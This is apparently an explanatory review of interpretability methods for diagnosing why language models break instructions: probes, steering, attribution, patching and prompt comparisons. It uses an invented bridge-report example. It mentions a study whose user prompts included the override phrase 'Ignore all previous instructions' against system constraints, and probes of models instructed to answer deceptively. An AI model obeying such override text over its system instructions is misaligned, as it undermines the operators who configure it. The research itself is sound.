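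Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, labelled runs by whether the response followed the instruction. They combined five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain keywords, with the same 100 tasks, and tested four models with between about 4 and 13 billion parameters. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a compliant run above a failing one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes at the last input token scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks, but between 0.50 and 0.56 on a type of instruction left out of training.

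So something in the activations predicted success before the model had written anything. That falls well short of showing that the model knew it was about to disobey. If the probe had picked up a general signal of coming failure, it should have worked on new types of instruction, and it didn't. Within one type, some prompts are harder than others, and a probe can predict failure from whatever makes them hard.

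To find out what the probe's direction represents, Heo and colleagues changed 20 of the prompts and compared the effects on the activations with that direction. In the two Llama-2 models they checked, rewording a prompt moved the activations more closely along the direction than making the instruction easier or the task more familiar did. They conclude that models fail at clear instructions because the encoding of a prompt is sensitive to its phrasing. If so, some of those failures might be comprehension failures. But a new wording could also make a rule easier to retrieve, or strengthen it against a default response, and comparing directions doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Adding the direction to the activations raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points.

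Even when a label looks unambiguous, a probe may be able to predict it from something else that coincides with it. Long and colleagues told models to judge statements truthfully or deceptively, and trained probes to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". Llama-3.1-8B judged 97 per cent of simple affirmative statements correctly under the truthful instruction and 10 per cent under the deceptive one. Its answers under the deceptive instruction were therefore nearly always the reverse of the truth. A probe could predict them by detecting the coming answer, or by detecting whether the statement was true and reversing that. The probe's accuracy alone can't show whether the activations represented the answer or the truth of the statement.

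### Which instruction will win

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examine the activations of a model that regularly breaks instructions it can follow. They wrote 41 pairs of constraints that a response can't satisfy together, such as using JSON (a data format) and using plain prose. A program checked which constraint each response followed. In the conflict condition, the system message contained one constraint and the user's message the other. The researchers tested every pair in both arrangements, with 50 tasks and 25 combinations of phrasing. The user's wording ranged from a plain request to "Ignore all previous instructions."

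When only one constraint was present, all eight models followed it at least 94 per cent of the time, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain most of the failures. When constraints conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system constraint ranged from 10 per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96 per cent.

To probe this model, Balp-Straffon and colleagues labelled each conflict by which side won and used equal numbers of both outcomes. They took the activations at the last input token and found a direction in three ways. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations when the system and the user win, the simplest direction is

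μ₊ − μ₋.

A second method corrects this for how the activations vary within each group, which the matrix Σ describes:

Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

The third was logistic regression. The best accuracy over all layers was 0.81 for the simple difference, 0.97 for the corrected difference and 0.92 for logistic regression.

The model usually follows some constraints over others, so the outcome is partly predictable without the activations. A classifier that received only the pair of constraints, the phrasings and which side had which constraint reached an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The activations therefore added 17 percentage points. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 0.50, as expected.

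These probes predict whether the model will follow the system or the user, but they don't show whether it understood the instruction it didn't follow. If the model had lost the system's rule entirely by the time it answered, it would follow the user, and the probe could detect that just as well as it could detect a rule that was active but outweighed. The last input token is also where the network computes the first token of the response. A JSON response normally starts with an opening brace, so predicting the first token is almost the same as predicting the outcome. Balp-Straffon and colleagues say that high accuracy is to be expected, because a model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference somewhere.

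The results for other models are weaker than they first appear. The best probes reached 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the response and 0.93 on gpt-oss-20b at the first token, when all or part of the response already existed. Probes on these two models also remained accurate when trained and tested at the same position, including at the end of the system message. At that point, the model had not yet reached the user's constraint and could not have settled any conflict, so the probe must have been using features of the system message that make one outcome more likely.

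Recognising a conflict is different from resolving it. Gemma-3-27B commented on the contradiction in 34.3 per cent of its responses to conflicts, compared with 5.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Yet putting a constraint in the system message made almost no difference to whether Gemma-3-27B followed it, possibly because its template adds the system message to the user's turn. A probe could detect conflicts very accurately in such a model without predicting which instruction the model will follow.

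### Steering with the probe's direction

The three methods found quite different directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Averaged over layers, its absolute value was 0.022 between the simple and the corrected difference, 0.069 between the simple difference and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the corrected difference and logistic regression. Several unrelated directions can separate the same two groups, so finding one doesn't prove that the model uses it.

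Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested this by steering Llama-3.1-8B. During generation, they added αv to the activations h at one layer, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. They used four conflicts: JSON versus plain text, bulleted versus numbered lists, past versus present tense, and opening with "Hello" versus "Greetings". Without steering, 13.2% of the intelligible responses followed the system's instruction.

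The direction that best separated the outcomes raised this only to 0.156. The average of four logistic probes, each trained on one conflict, raised it to 0.530. These figures exclude broken text because it can pass a check by accident. Under one setting, 0.276 of all responses counted as following the system, although 98.3 per cent of the text was repetition loops. The checker could also misclassify fluent text. When the system instruction called for the present tense and the user asked for the past, one steered response slipped into the future tense, and the program counted it as present.

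When the system asked for plain English and the user for JSON, steering made the model follow the system in 85 per cent of intelligible responses. When the system asked for JSON and the user for plain English, steering had almost no effect. The vector may therefore have pushed the model towards plain English rather than towards following the system. Steering also changed the tense in only one of the two arrangements.

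Lists and greetings changed in both. The same vector led to bulleted lists when the system prompt specified bullets and numbered lists when it specified numbers. The vector can't specify both, so the model must have got the choice from the prompt. This is fairly good evidence that the model could still recover the rule it had failed to follow. But steering in the middle of the network could also cause later layers to retrieve a rule they would otherwise have missed, so the model may still have lost the instruction in the failing run. The evidence also covers only four conflicts in one model.

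### Control tasks

A probe with enough weights can learn a labelling for itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks*. Suppose a probe identifies whether a word is a noun or a verb. In the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "bridge" always gets one number and "crack" another. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised which word goes with which. The difference

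selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

shows how much of the result could be due to memorising.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues shuffled the labels of individual runs, which is a different check from a control task. A probe that memorises shuffled labels still fails on new runs, because their labels are unrelated to the ones it was trained on. In a control task, each word keeps its arbitrary label in the test, so memorising the labels helps there too.

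For the bridge example, the tester can write 40 versions of the opening line and give each an arbitrary label that stays the same whichever report follows. If the probe scores 0.95 on what the rule says and 0.93 on the arbitrary labels, it may only be recognising 40 strings of words. If the second score is 0.60 instead, memorising explains much less of the first. Testing on new wordings also matters, because the probe can't have memorised them.

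If the reports under one rule are longer or have more headings, a probe may separate them from the others without any information about the rule. Probes therefore need a baseline that uses only superficial features of the prompt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* compared its probes with one that used only the number of words in the prompt. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) puts a similar concern in its title.

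### From information to representation

A successful probe shows that activations carry information about a property. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding argues that activations represent the property only if the model also uses that information in its task and the activations can misrepresent the property.

The steering experiments showed why we need to test whether the model uses a signal, since the direction that separated best had almost no effect. A probe can also find very little even though the model's activations contain a signal that can control its behaviour. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, studied world action models, which control robots by jointly modelling how a scene will look and how the robot should move. These models often repeat a movement from training regardless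 of the new instruction. Ji and colleagues trained one of them further on scenes in which the same starting image came with different instructions, and compared it with the original.

Their probe predicted whether each image patch belonged to the object named in the instruction. Averaged over layers and components, its accuracy was 77.5 per cent in the model with the extra training and 51.5 per cent in the original, where chance is 50 per cent. A tester might conclude that the original model never encoded which object to pick up.

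To check, the researchers isolated the part of the activations that changes with the instruction. They subtracted the activations at object B from those at object A, first when the instruction named A, which gives Δ(A), and then when it named B, which gives Δ(B). The objects look the same both times, so their appearance cancels out in

I = (Δ(A) − Δ(B)) / 2.

Adding 32 times this vector at the named object raised the original model's success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8 to 53.0 per cent. The signal was present but small, with a length of 3.4 at one of the earlier layers, compared with 26.1 for the part that stayed the same under both instructions. Ji and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for another object outweighed it. But the amplified vector is far larger than anything in the original run, so this result doesn't establish what effect the signal had in that run.

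A probe that performs near chance is weak evidence that the model lost the instruction or failed to understand it. The evidence is stronger if the same probe works well on compliant runs at the same layer and position.

Harding's third requirement matters most for comprehension, because a comprehension failure is a case of misrepresentation, but testers easily overlook it. If the activations always contain the words of the prompt, a probe can read "no bullet points" from them even when the model has taken the line as a note to the inspectors. To detect the misreading, the tester needs to train the probe on labels for whom the rule addresses. Some training prompts would place the line inside the inspectors' form, where it is addressed to them, and others would address it clearly to the model. If the probe classifies the failing runs with the first group, that suggests a comprehension failure.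 The case is stronger if steering the activations towards the second group makes the model write a single sentence.

### A probe for the bridge report

A developer could place one of two rules above each of several hundred inspection reports, either a ban on bullet points or a request for them, and word each rule in many ways. The developer would then train a probe to predict from the activations at the last input token which rule was given. This training is routine, but what the result means depends on which runs the probe is tested on.

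In compliant runs, the rule and the output always match, so a probe that detects the upcoming output will seem to detect the rule. The developer should therefore test the probe only on runs in which the model broke the ban on bullets, and on an equal number in which the rule required bullets and the model used them. All these runs end in a list, so the probe can't use the upcoming output to tell the two groups apart. If it was detecting the output rather than the rule, it will classify both groups as requests for bullets.

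With invented numbers, the report could read: "In 168 of 200 failing runs, a probe at the last input token classified the rule as a ban on bullet points. It gave the same classification in 14 of 200 runs where the rule was to use bullet points. Information about the rule's content was therefore present when the model began its list. We have not shown that the model used this information or applied the rule to its own answer."

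Such a probe describes the failing runs as a group. Its reading of any single run may be wrong, as it was in 32 of the 200. It also detects only the distinction that its labels define.

### Putting activations into words

Some methods let a tester ask open questions about activations. They come closest to questioning the model during the failing run, because the activations are already fixed when the tester asks, so the question can't change them by mentioning the instruction.

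Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) takes the activations at one token and inserts them at a chosen position in a separate prompt. That prompt might ask the model to repeat or describe whatever is at that position, and the model's continuation serves as the description. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a language model as a decoder on activations from many prompts, paired with questions and answers about those prompts. Activation oracles (Karvonen et al., 2025) extend this training to a wider range of tasks. In some tests, the oracles had to uncover information that researchers had trained into a model but that did not appear in the text the model was processing.

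A tester with the bridge report could insert the activations from the last input token into the decoder and ask what form the reply must take. Suppose the decoder answers, "A single sentence without bullets." It could have worked this out itself in at least two ways. The activations might encode only the words "no bullet points", which the decoder interprets correctly although the failing run misinterpreted them. As with the separate query, the understanding would then belong to a different computation. Or the activations might encode only that someone wants a summary of a technical report, and the decoder might guess a likely format from the question.

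Tests so far mostly show that a decoder can recover facts the researchers already knew, such as what a prompt contained or what a model had learned. A decoder that only reproduced the prompt would pass many of these tests but miss every case in which the model misunderstood it. Before using a decoder to diagnose a failure, a tester should run the same controls as for a same-context question, with the rule deleted or replaced, and add runs in which the model is known to have misread the rule.

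*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models from July 2026, avoids a second language model. Its method, the Jacobian lens, ranks the words that an activation tends to make a model say, now or later. For each layer l, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations h(l) at a token t affects the activations at the final layer, at that token and every later token t′. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

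J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t).

They then treat J(l)·h(l) as if it were the final layer's output and convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens describe the activation. Because J(l) is an average over many contexts, the scores reflect what the model could say in general, not only what it is about to say.

Interventions support the method better than examples alone. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. After they swapped the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

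The lens is still hard to apply to a broken rule. It gives a list of single tokens without grammar, and the readings in roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. If "bullet" appears just before the model begins its list, the word could come from the ban, from the lists in the report or from the coming answer. The study found that mentioning a concept can make it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it does. Telling a model to ignore a concept also made it appear more often than saying nothing about it.

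A word's absence from the lens output is no easier to interpret. In one experiment, Claude read a passage about past events and had to predict the next word. It chose a past-tense verb, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. When the question asked explicitly when the events took place, "past" did appear. The model had used the passage's tense both times, but the lens showed it only when the task was to name it. Similarly, a ban on bullet points could be active in a failing run without ever appearing in the lens output.

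## Testing whether the instruction was present and outweighed

A probe can show that the activations of a failing run carried information about the rule. An override also requires that the rule made the bulleted list less likely in that run, but a stronger influence favoured the list. These are causal claims, so a researcher has to change the run to test them. If the failure was an override, deleting the rule should make a bullet mark more probable, and keeping the rule while weakening the other influence should produce a single sentence.

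If the model lost the instruction, deleting the rule should not change its output. Weakening the competing influence might still lead the model to produce a sentence, but it would do so just as often without the rule.

### Measuring the push

The cheapest measurement needs only the probabilities of the next token. The researcher runs the failing prompt with the rule and without it, and compares how probable a bullet mark is as the first token. If P₀ is its probability without the rule and P₁ its probability with the rule, then

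suppression = P₀ − P₁.

When a probability is near 0 or 1, a small change in it can reflect a large change in the model's token scores. A fall from 0.999 to 0.95 is a suppression of 0.049, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.55 is a suppression of 0.15. On the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), the first fall is a push of 3.96 and the second a push of 0.65. When only two tokens are possible, the log-odds equal the difference between their scores.

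Direct logit attribution shows which parts of the network produced a score ("logit" is another name for the score). In each layer, two components add to the activations at a token: attention, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token's activations separately. The final activations are therefore a sum:

h = e + Σ (a(l) + m(l)), with the sum running over all layers l,

where e is the token's starting vector, a(l) is the output of attention in layer l and m(l) that of the feed-forward network. To get the score of a token v, the network rescales h and takes its dot product with a vector u(v) for that token. The score therefore splits into one contribution from each component c:

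contribution of c to v = c · u(v) / rms(h).

Here rms(h) is the root mean square of h in the actual run, and u(v) includes the fixed gains of the rescaling step.

The table continues the earlier bridge example with two possible first tokens. Its numbers, again invented, illustrate where the scores might come from.

| Source of the score | Bullet mark, no rule | Bullet mark, with rule | "The", no rule | "The", with rule |
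|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late attention | 1.04 | −0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Late feed-forward networks | 5.30 | 5.20 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Everything else | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Total | 8.44 | 6.60 | 5.50 | 5.75 |

The rule lowers the bullet mark's score by 1.84, almost entirely through attention, and slightly raises the score of "The". But the bullet mark still scores 0.85 higher than "The", so its probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.70. The late feed-forward networks favour the bullet mark by 2.70 even with the rule in the prompt.

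Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A contribution of 5.20 to the bullet mark would not favour it over "The" if "The" received 5.20 as well. Attribution also misses indirect effects. If an attention head in an early layer causes a later feed-forward network to favour a list, attribution assigns the whole effect to the later network.

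Activation patching captures indirect effects too. The researcher saves the activations at one layer and position of a donor run, then repeats the failing run with the saved activations substituted at the same layer and position. The remaining layers compute from there. If the bullet mark's probability changes, the activations at that point affected the output.

An obvious donor is a run that succeeded, such as one of the fifteen inspection reports for which the model wrote a single sentence. A second sample from the failing prompt would not work, because it differs only in the random draw. If the patch turns the list into a sentence, the successful run may have supplied an instruction that the failing run had lost, or it may have lacked the failing run's strong tendency to write a list. The result is therefore consistent with both a lost instruction and an overridden one.

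A more useful donor is the failing prompt without the rule. Patching its activations into the failing run removes whatever the rule had contributed at that point. If the bullet mark then becomes more probable, the rule had been lowering its probability.

### Forbidden words in Qwen2.5

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used all of these measurements to study violations of a simple kind of rule in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers. Each of 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France or "bush" for the end of the proverb about a bird in the hand. The model received each prompt once with only a request to answer in one word and once with an added ban on the obvious word.

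The model broke the ban more often when P₀, the probability of the obvious word without the ban, was higher. Over 16 samples per prompt, it used the banned word 5.4 per cent of the time when P₀ was below 0.2 and 43.9 per cent when P₀ was 0.8 or more, though individual prompts varied widely around this trend.

Rana then looked at the greedy answers, 624 of which broke the ban. The table shows how the ban changed the word's probability. The figures in the middle row follow from the others by subtraction.

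| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Failures (624) | Successes (1,876) |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 0.1 | 249 (39.9%) | 54.1% |
| Fell by 0.1 or less, or did not change | 205 (32.9%) | 33.1% |
| Rose | 170 (27.2%) | 12.8% |

Rana calls the 249 cases override failures. In these, the ban made the word less likely, but the model still produced it. Only this group directly supports "understood but outweighed", although the ban could have had this effect without the model understanding it.

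The 205 cases with little change don't show whether the model understood the ban. A model that had misread or lost the ban would produce this result, but so could one that registered it and had been almost certain to produce the banned output without it. P₀ was at least 0.8 in 438 of the 624 failures, and a fall from 0.999 to 0.95 would count as little change even though it takes a strong effect to produce it.

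In the other 170 cases, naming the word made it more likely, an effect that Rana calls priming. The model may have taken the ban as a cue for the word. Or it may have understood the ban, and the ban may have lowered the word's score by 1.0 while the mention of the word raised it by 1.5. The net change alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

Attribution shows that the late feed-forward layers promoted the banned word. For prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the feed-forward network in the last layer added 12.4 to the word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention in that layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups. The model's tendency to produce the word was therefore about equally strong in both, and the ban weakened it less in the failures.

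That looks more like an instruction with too little effect than one outweighed by an unusually strong competing influence. As Rana notes, part of the difference follows from the definition of failure, because the model breaks the ban only where the banned word keeps a high probability. The attribution also measures only what the layer contributed to the banned word, so it doesn't show what the same layer contributed to other possible answers.

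In the patching experiment, Rana took activations at the last input token from the run without the ban and put them into the run with it. Patching any of the first 18 layers had almost no effect. When the model had obeyed the ban, patching the last layer raised the banned word's probability by 0.38. When it had failed to obey, patching late layers lowered that probability by as much as 0.15, as if the ban had been making the word more likely.

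This result provides little evidence about the 249 override cases. The 125 failures in the experiment came equally from five ranges of P₀, so only 25 of them had a P₀ of at least 0.8. At low P₀, a failure usually means that the ban made the word more likely, and such cases probably dominate the average. Patching the last layer also adds no causal evidence, because it just reproduces the output of the run without the ban. Rana did not weaken the feed-forward push to see whether the model would then obey.

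An earlier version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* attributed 87.5 per cent of the failures to priming and 12.5 per cent to override. It counted a failure as priming if the model attended more to the banned word than to "do not". The corrected version finds this pattern in 89.6 per cent of failures but also in 92.6 per cent of successes, so the pattern can't explain the failures.

### The effect of the words alone

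Partial suppression is weaker evidence that the model understands the ban than the earlier version assumed, because a sentence can make a word less likely just by containing it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 Small that does this. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the context, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

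That sentence does not forbid "love". A head of this kind would lower the score of "Paris" equally after "Do not use the word 'Paris'" and after "'Paris' is a lovely word". Rana compared prompts with the ban only to prompts without it, so it is unclear how much of the suppression came from mentioning the word rather than from banning it.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, disabled attention heads one at a time in a model that had been told not to mention a word. They found that 29.7 per cent of the heads suppressed the word and 26.7 per cent promoted it. Their neutral prompts lacked both the ban and the word, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the word appearing in the prompt.

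*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) used better controls. Its prompts banned a concept, mentioned it without a ban, left it out, or banned something else. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe at the last token detected a banned concept most strongly in the early layers, and the signal faded in later ones, but it stayed high when the prompt mentioned the concept without banning it. The model therefore processed the two kinds of prompt differently, though averaging the activations over all tokens made the difference much smaller. The researchers excluded runs in which the model broke the ban, so someone diagnosing a failure would need to repeat the comparison on failing runs.

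For the bridge report, a tester could replace "no bullet points" with "some people like bullet points". Suppose the real rule lowers the bullet mark's probability from 0.95 to 0.70. If the replacement lowers it to 0.72, most of the effect comes from mentioning bullet points. If the replacement leaves it at 0.94, the effect depends on the ban. A version that requires bullet points should raise the probability, even though it also mentions them.

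### Competition between the prompt and memory

Researchers have studied competition inside models most closely in cases where the prompt contradicts a memorised fact. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small gave the false answer from the prompt in 96 per cent of cases, although the researchers had selected facts they thought it had memorised.

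They traced much of the support for the true answer to two attention heads, including the one McDougall and colleagues had studied. These heads attended to "Google" and lowered its score, with little direct effect on the score of "Apple". When they multiplied these heads' attention from the last token to "Google" by five, the share of true answers rose from 4 to about 50 per cent. In a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, a similar change to three heads raised the share from 30 to about 50 per cent. The change supplied no information about who developed the iPhone, so in many of these cases the fact must already have been available and the false statement had outweighed it.

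Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings but got a much smaller effect in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent.

They also found that the word "Redefine" had little effect on the answer. GPT-2 Small gave the true answer in 5.0 per cent of cases after "Redefine", 3.4 per cent after "Fact Check" and 6.4 per cent after "Assess". When they turned the second sentence into a question, "What company developed iPhone?", the share rose to 49.8 per cent. The model had mostly been completing a repeated sentence, so it would be a mistake to read "Google" as obedience to "Redefine" and conclude that the model understood the instruction.

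Later work supports a rough division between components that use the input and components that use memorised information. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied models that process images and text, and found that attention promotes answers based on the image, while feed-forward networks promote answers based on memorised expectations. Rana found a similar pattern in the last layer of Qwen2.5. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found little overlap between the components a model uses to answer from a supplied text and those it uses to answer from memory. If the same holds for instructions, a researcher could weaken a default response without damaging the components that carry information about the rule.

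The strength of the memory also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that a model that has already recalled its own answer is less likely to follow a contradictory text when the subject is popular, and that each unit of log-popularity lowers the odds by 31 to 40 per cent. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined conflicts between two memorised facts and located them in the last few layers of four models. It tentatively concludes that the prediction depends on which signal the prompt activates most strongly.

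### Whether "override" only redescribes an error

One could object that if the strongest signal always decides the output, every error is an override. A model that answers 418 to 17 × 24 must have given 418 a higher score than 408, but that doesn't show that it had worked out the right answer and something overrode it. On this view, saying that a list outweighed the rule means only that the model wrote a list.

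This objection is fair against a diagnosis that rests on attribution alone, because anyone can split any wrong answer's score into contributions and find some that favour that answer. But a diagnosis of override also predicts what will happen when a researcher weakens the competitor.

In the invented example, suppose the researcher halves the contributions of the late feed-forward networks to both tokens, and assume this doesn't affect the rescaling. With the rule in the prompt, the bullet mark then scores 4.00 and "The" scores 4.50, so the probability of a bullet mark falls from 0.70 to 0.38. Without the rule, the scores are 5.79 and 4.25, and the probability is 0.82. Halving the contributions therefore mostly leads to sentences, but only when the prompt contains the rule. The intervention adds no information about the rule, so the failing run must already have been using the rule.

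If the instruction had been lost, halving the contributions would give a probability of 0.82 with or without the rule. In the multiplication example, weakening whatever promoted 418 should reliably produce 408 only if the model had computed 408 somewhere. Otherwise, another wrong number would probably replace 418. An experiment can therefore refute the claim that an override occurred.

The run without the rule is essential as a control because a strong enough intervention will stop the list whatever the prompt contains. The choice of layers also needs a control. *ParamMute* (2025) weakened feed-forward layers linked to memorised knowledge so that models would rely more on a supplied text. Weakening random layers worked less well, and weakening the lowest layers made the answers follow the text much less. In one comparison, though, leaving out the weakening step increased reliance on memory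 by only about 0.8 per cent.

An intervention that adds words can't test whether the instruction was already present. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, monitored activations for abrupt changes and inserted sentences into the reasoning, such as "Wait. I am shifting my reasoning". Like any reminder, such a sentence may cause the model to retrieve a condition it had lost. The steering experiments by Balp-Straffon and colleagues added a vector instead of words, but they leave a similar doubt.

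Weakening a component in an early layer can have the same side effect. A researcher can avoid this by holding the attention weights at their values from the failing run, or by intervening only in the last layers. Removing the competitor by editing the prompt requires no access to the network's internals, but it changes the input to every layer.

Stopping the wrong output is not enough to establish an override, because the model may replace it with something else that is not the right output. In the question version of the iPhone test, Dotsinski and colleagues applied the change to the two heads in GPT-2 Small and cut the number of false answers from 2,171 to 175. True answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, and the other 1,403 answers were neither true nor false. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) counts such answers separately when it disables feed-forward networks. In the bridge example,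 a numbered list or broken text would not be evidence that the rule had been present and outweighed.

A failed intervention doesn't rule out an override either. McDougall and colleagues found that when they disabled heads that copy a name into the answer, later components partly made up for the loss. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of this compensation, because they had less to suppress. Disabling a competitor may similarly have little effect if another component compensates. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that a head can switch between favouring the prompt and favouring memory when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A researcher should therefore identify the competitor on one set of inspection reports and test the intervention on another.

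The objection still partly holds when the instruction has very little effect. Suppose the rule reduces the bullet mark's lead from 2.94 to 2.90. The rule pushed in the right direction and the default response outweighed it, but calling this an override would hide that the rule had almost no influence. The threshold of 0.1 in *Semantic Gravity Wells* is one way to exclude such cases, but any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so a report should give the size of the effect.

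With the invented figures for the bridge example, the report could read: "Deleting the rule raised the probability of a bullet mark from 0.70 to 0.95. Replacing it with a neutral mention of bullet points raised the probability to 0.94. When we halved the output of the late feed-forward networks, the probability was 0.38 with the rule and 0.82 without it, and the model wrote intelligible single sentences. The rule therefore reduced the chance of a list in this run, but these networks outweighed it."

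## Comparing rates across prompts

Halving the output of chosen layers requires access to the model's weights. Someone who can only send prompts and read replies can still experiment by changing the prompt and counting how often the model breaks the rule. The resulting rate over many runs is better evidence about the model than a single list is, but only indirect evidence about that list.

### Four prompts

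The basic design needs four prompts, each run many times. For the bridge example they could be:

1. The failing prompt: the opening line, the report with its bulleted lists, and "What are the main defects?"
2. The no-conflict twin: the same opening line and a report of the same length, but with the lists rewritten as paragraphs and the question "What is the overall condition of the bridge?"
3. The same competitor without the instruction: the failing prompt minus its opening line.
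4. The ability control: a short paragraph naming the five defects, followed by "Put all five into one sentence."

The four explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Failing prompt | No-conflict twin | Competitor, no instruction | Ability control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension failure | Lists | Breaks the rule, unless the lists caused the misreading | Lists about as often as with the rule | A good sentence |
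| Instruction loss | Lists | Breaks the rule if length caused the loss, follows it if the lists did | Lists about as often as with the rule | A good sentence |
| Override | Lists | Follows the rule | Lists more often than with the rule | A good sentence |
| Execution failure | Failed attempts at a sentence | Failed attempts, if the content is as hard to fit in | Whatever training favours | Failed attempts |

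The twin needs its own baseline. A model that ignores the opening line may still write no bullet points when nothing calls for a list. The opening line also requires a single sentence, and without it the model would probably write several. Single-sentence answers to the twin therefore show that the rule had an effect there, while the absence of bullets shows very little. The tester can confirm this by running the twin without its opening line.

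Suppose the model writes lists in 70 per cent of runs with the rule and 95 per cent without it, as in the earlier invented example. The rule clearly has some effect, but these rates don't establish an override. If the runs cover many inspection reports, the model may have lost the rule completely in 74 per cent of runs and followed it perfectly in the rest. It would then write lists in about 70 per cent of runs (0.74 × 0.95), even though no override occurred.

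Repeated samples from one prompt can rule out this mixture. If a model answers without a reasoning trace, its probabilities for the first token are the same in every sample from the same input. Suppose the exact failing prompt produces 70 lists in 100 samples, and 95 in 100 when the tester deletes the rule. The rule then made a list less likely in every run that included it, at least when the first token decides the format. The tester still has to replace the rule with a neutral mention of bullet points, because the words alone may make a list less likely.

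### How a twin can mislead

If the twin restores compliance, the lists in the report contributed to the failure. They may have outweighed the rule, or drawn attention away from it so that the model never retrieved it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found high compliance when only one constraint was present, which left the same question open.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for factual questions, using cases in which pressure in a conversation had led a model to adopt a wrong answer. The answer was correct in 68 of 126 cases with the full conversation in the context, and in 96 without the text that had triggered the change. The trigger therefore affected the answer in many cases, but the comparison does not show how.

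A tester can try to separate these explanations by keeping one page of bulleted defects just before the question and varying the amount of plain text between that page and the rule. If the rate of lists rises with distance until it matches the rate without the rule, loss of the instruction is the better explanation. If the rate levels off clearly below that, the rule still has some influence at long distances. But a distant rule may also be retrieved weakly and then outweighed, and the tester can't tell from the number of lists at what distance the rule goes from being outweighed to being lost.

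The tester should also check that the twin's effect is large compared with the effect of wording. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that process images and text. It selected questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure, then applied five kinds of pressure, each in four wordings. On the log-odds scale, the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between wordings of the same kind. If the two spreads had been equal, a difference between kinds of pressure could have come from the phrasing of a single template.

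### Rewording the instruction

If the model breaks "Reply in one sentence, no bullet points" but obeys "Answer in a single sentence without a list", the wording is a more likely cause than a strong preference for lists. If it breaks the rule in every wording, it is less likely to have read one phrase oddly, though the other explanations remain possible.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee this kind of consistency. If a model followed a rule on 95 per cent of prompts and its failures were independent, it would follow the rule on all of ten prompts only 60 per cent of the time. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that advanced models now score near the ceiling on standard tests, and examine consistency across related prompts instead.

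Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured how a prompt's wording affects whether models follow a strict output format. They gave eight open models 4,000 short news articles and asked them to assign each article to one of four categories and return JSON with three fields: the category, a phrase copied from the article, and three copied terms. They wrote the prompt in four wordings and ran each three times. The table gives the share of valid outputs for three of the models.

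| Model | Original wording | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 0.7% | 58.0% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.0% | 8.8% | 15.2% | 44.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% | 40.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category under each rewording as under the original at least 94 per cent of the time. With the original wording, its output was either valid in all three runs or invalid in all three for 91.4 per cent of the articles, so chance doesn't explain the collapse in format. Maiti and Chowdhury conclude that a model's understanding of the task can remain stable even when it fails to follow the instructions.

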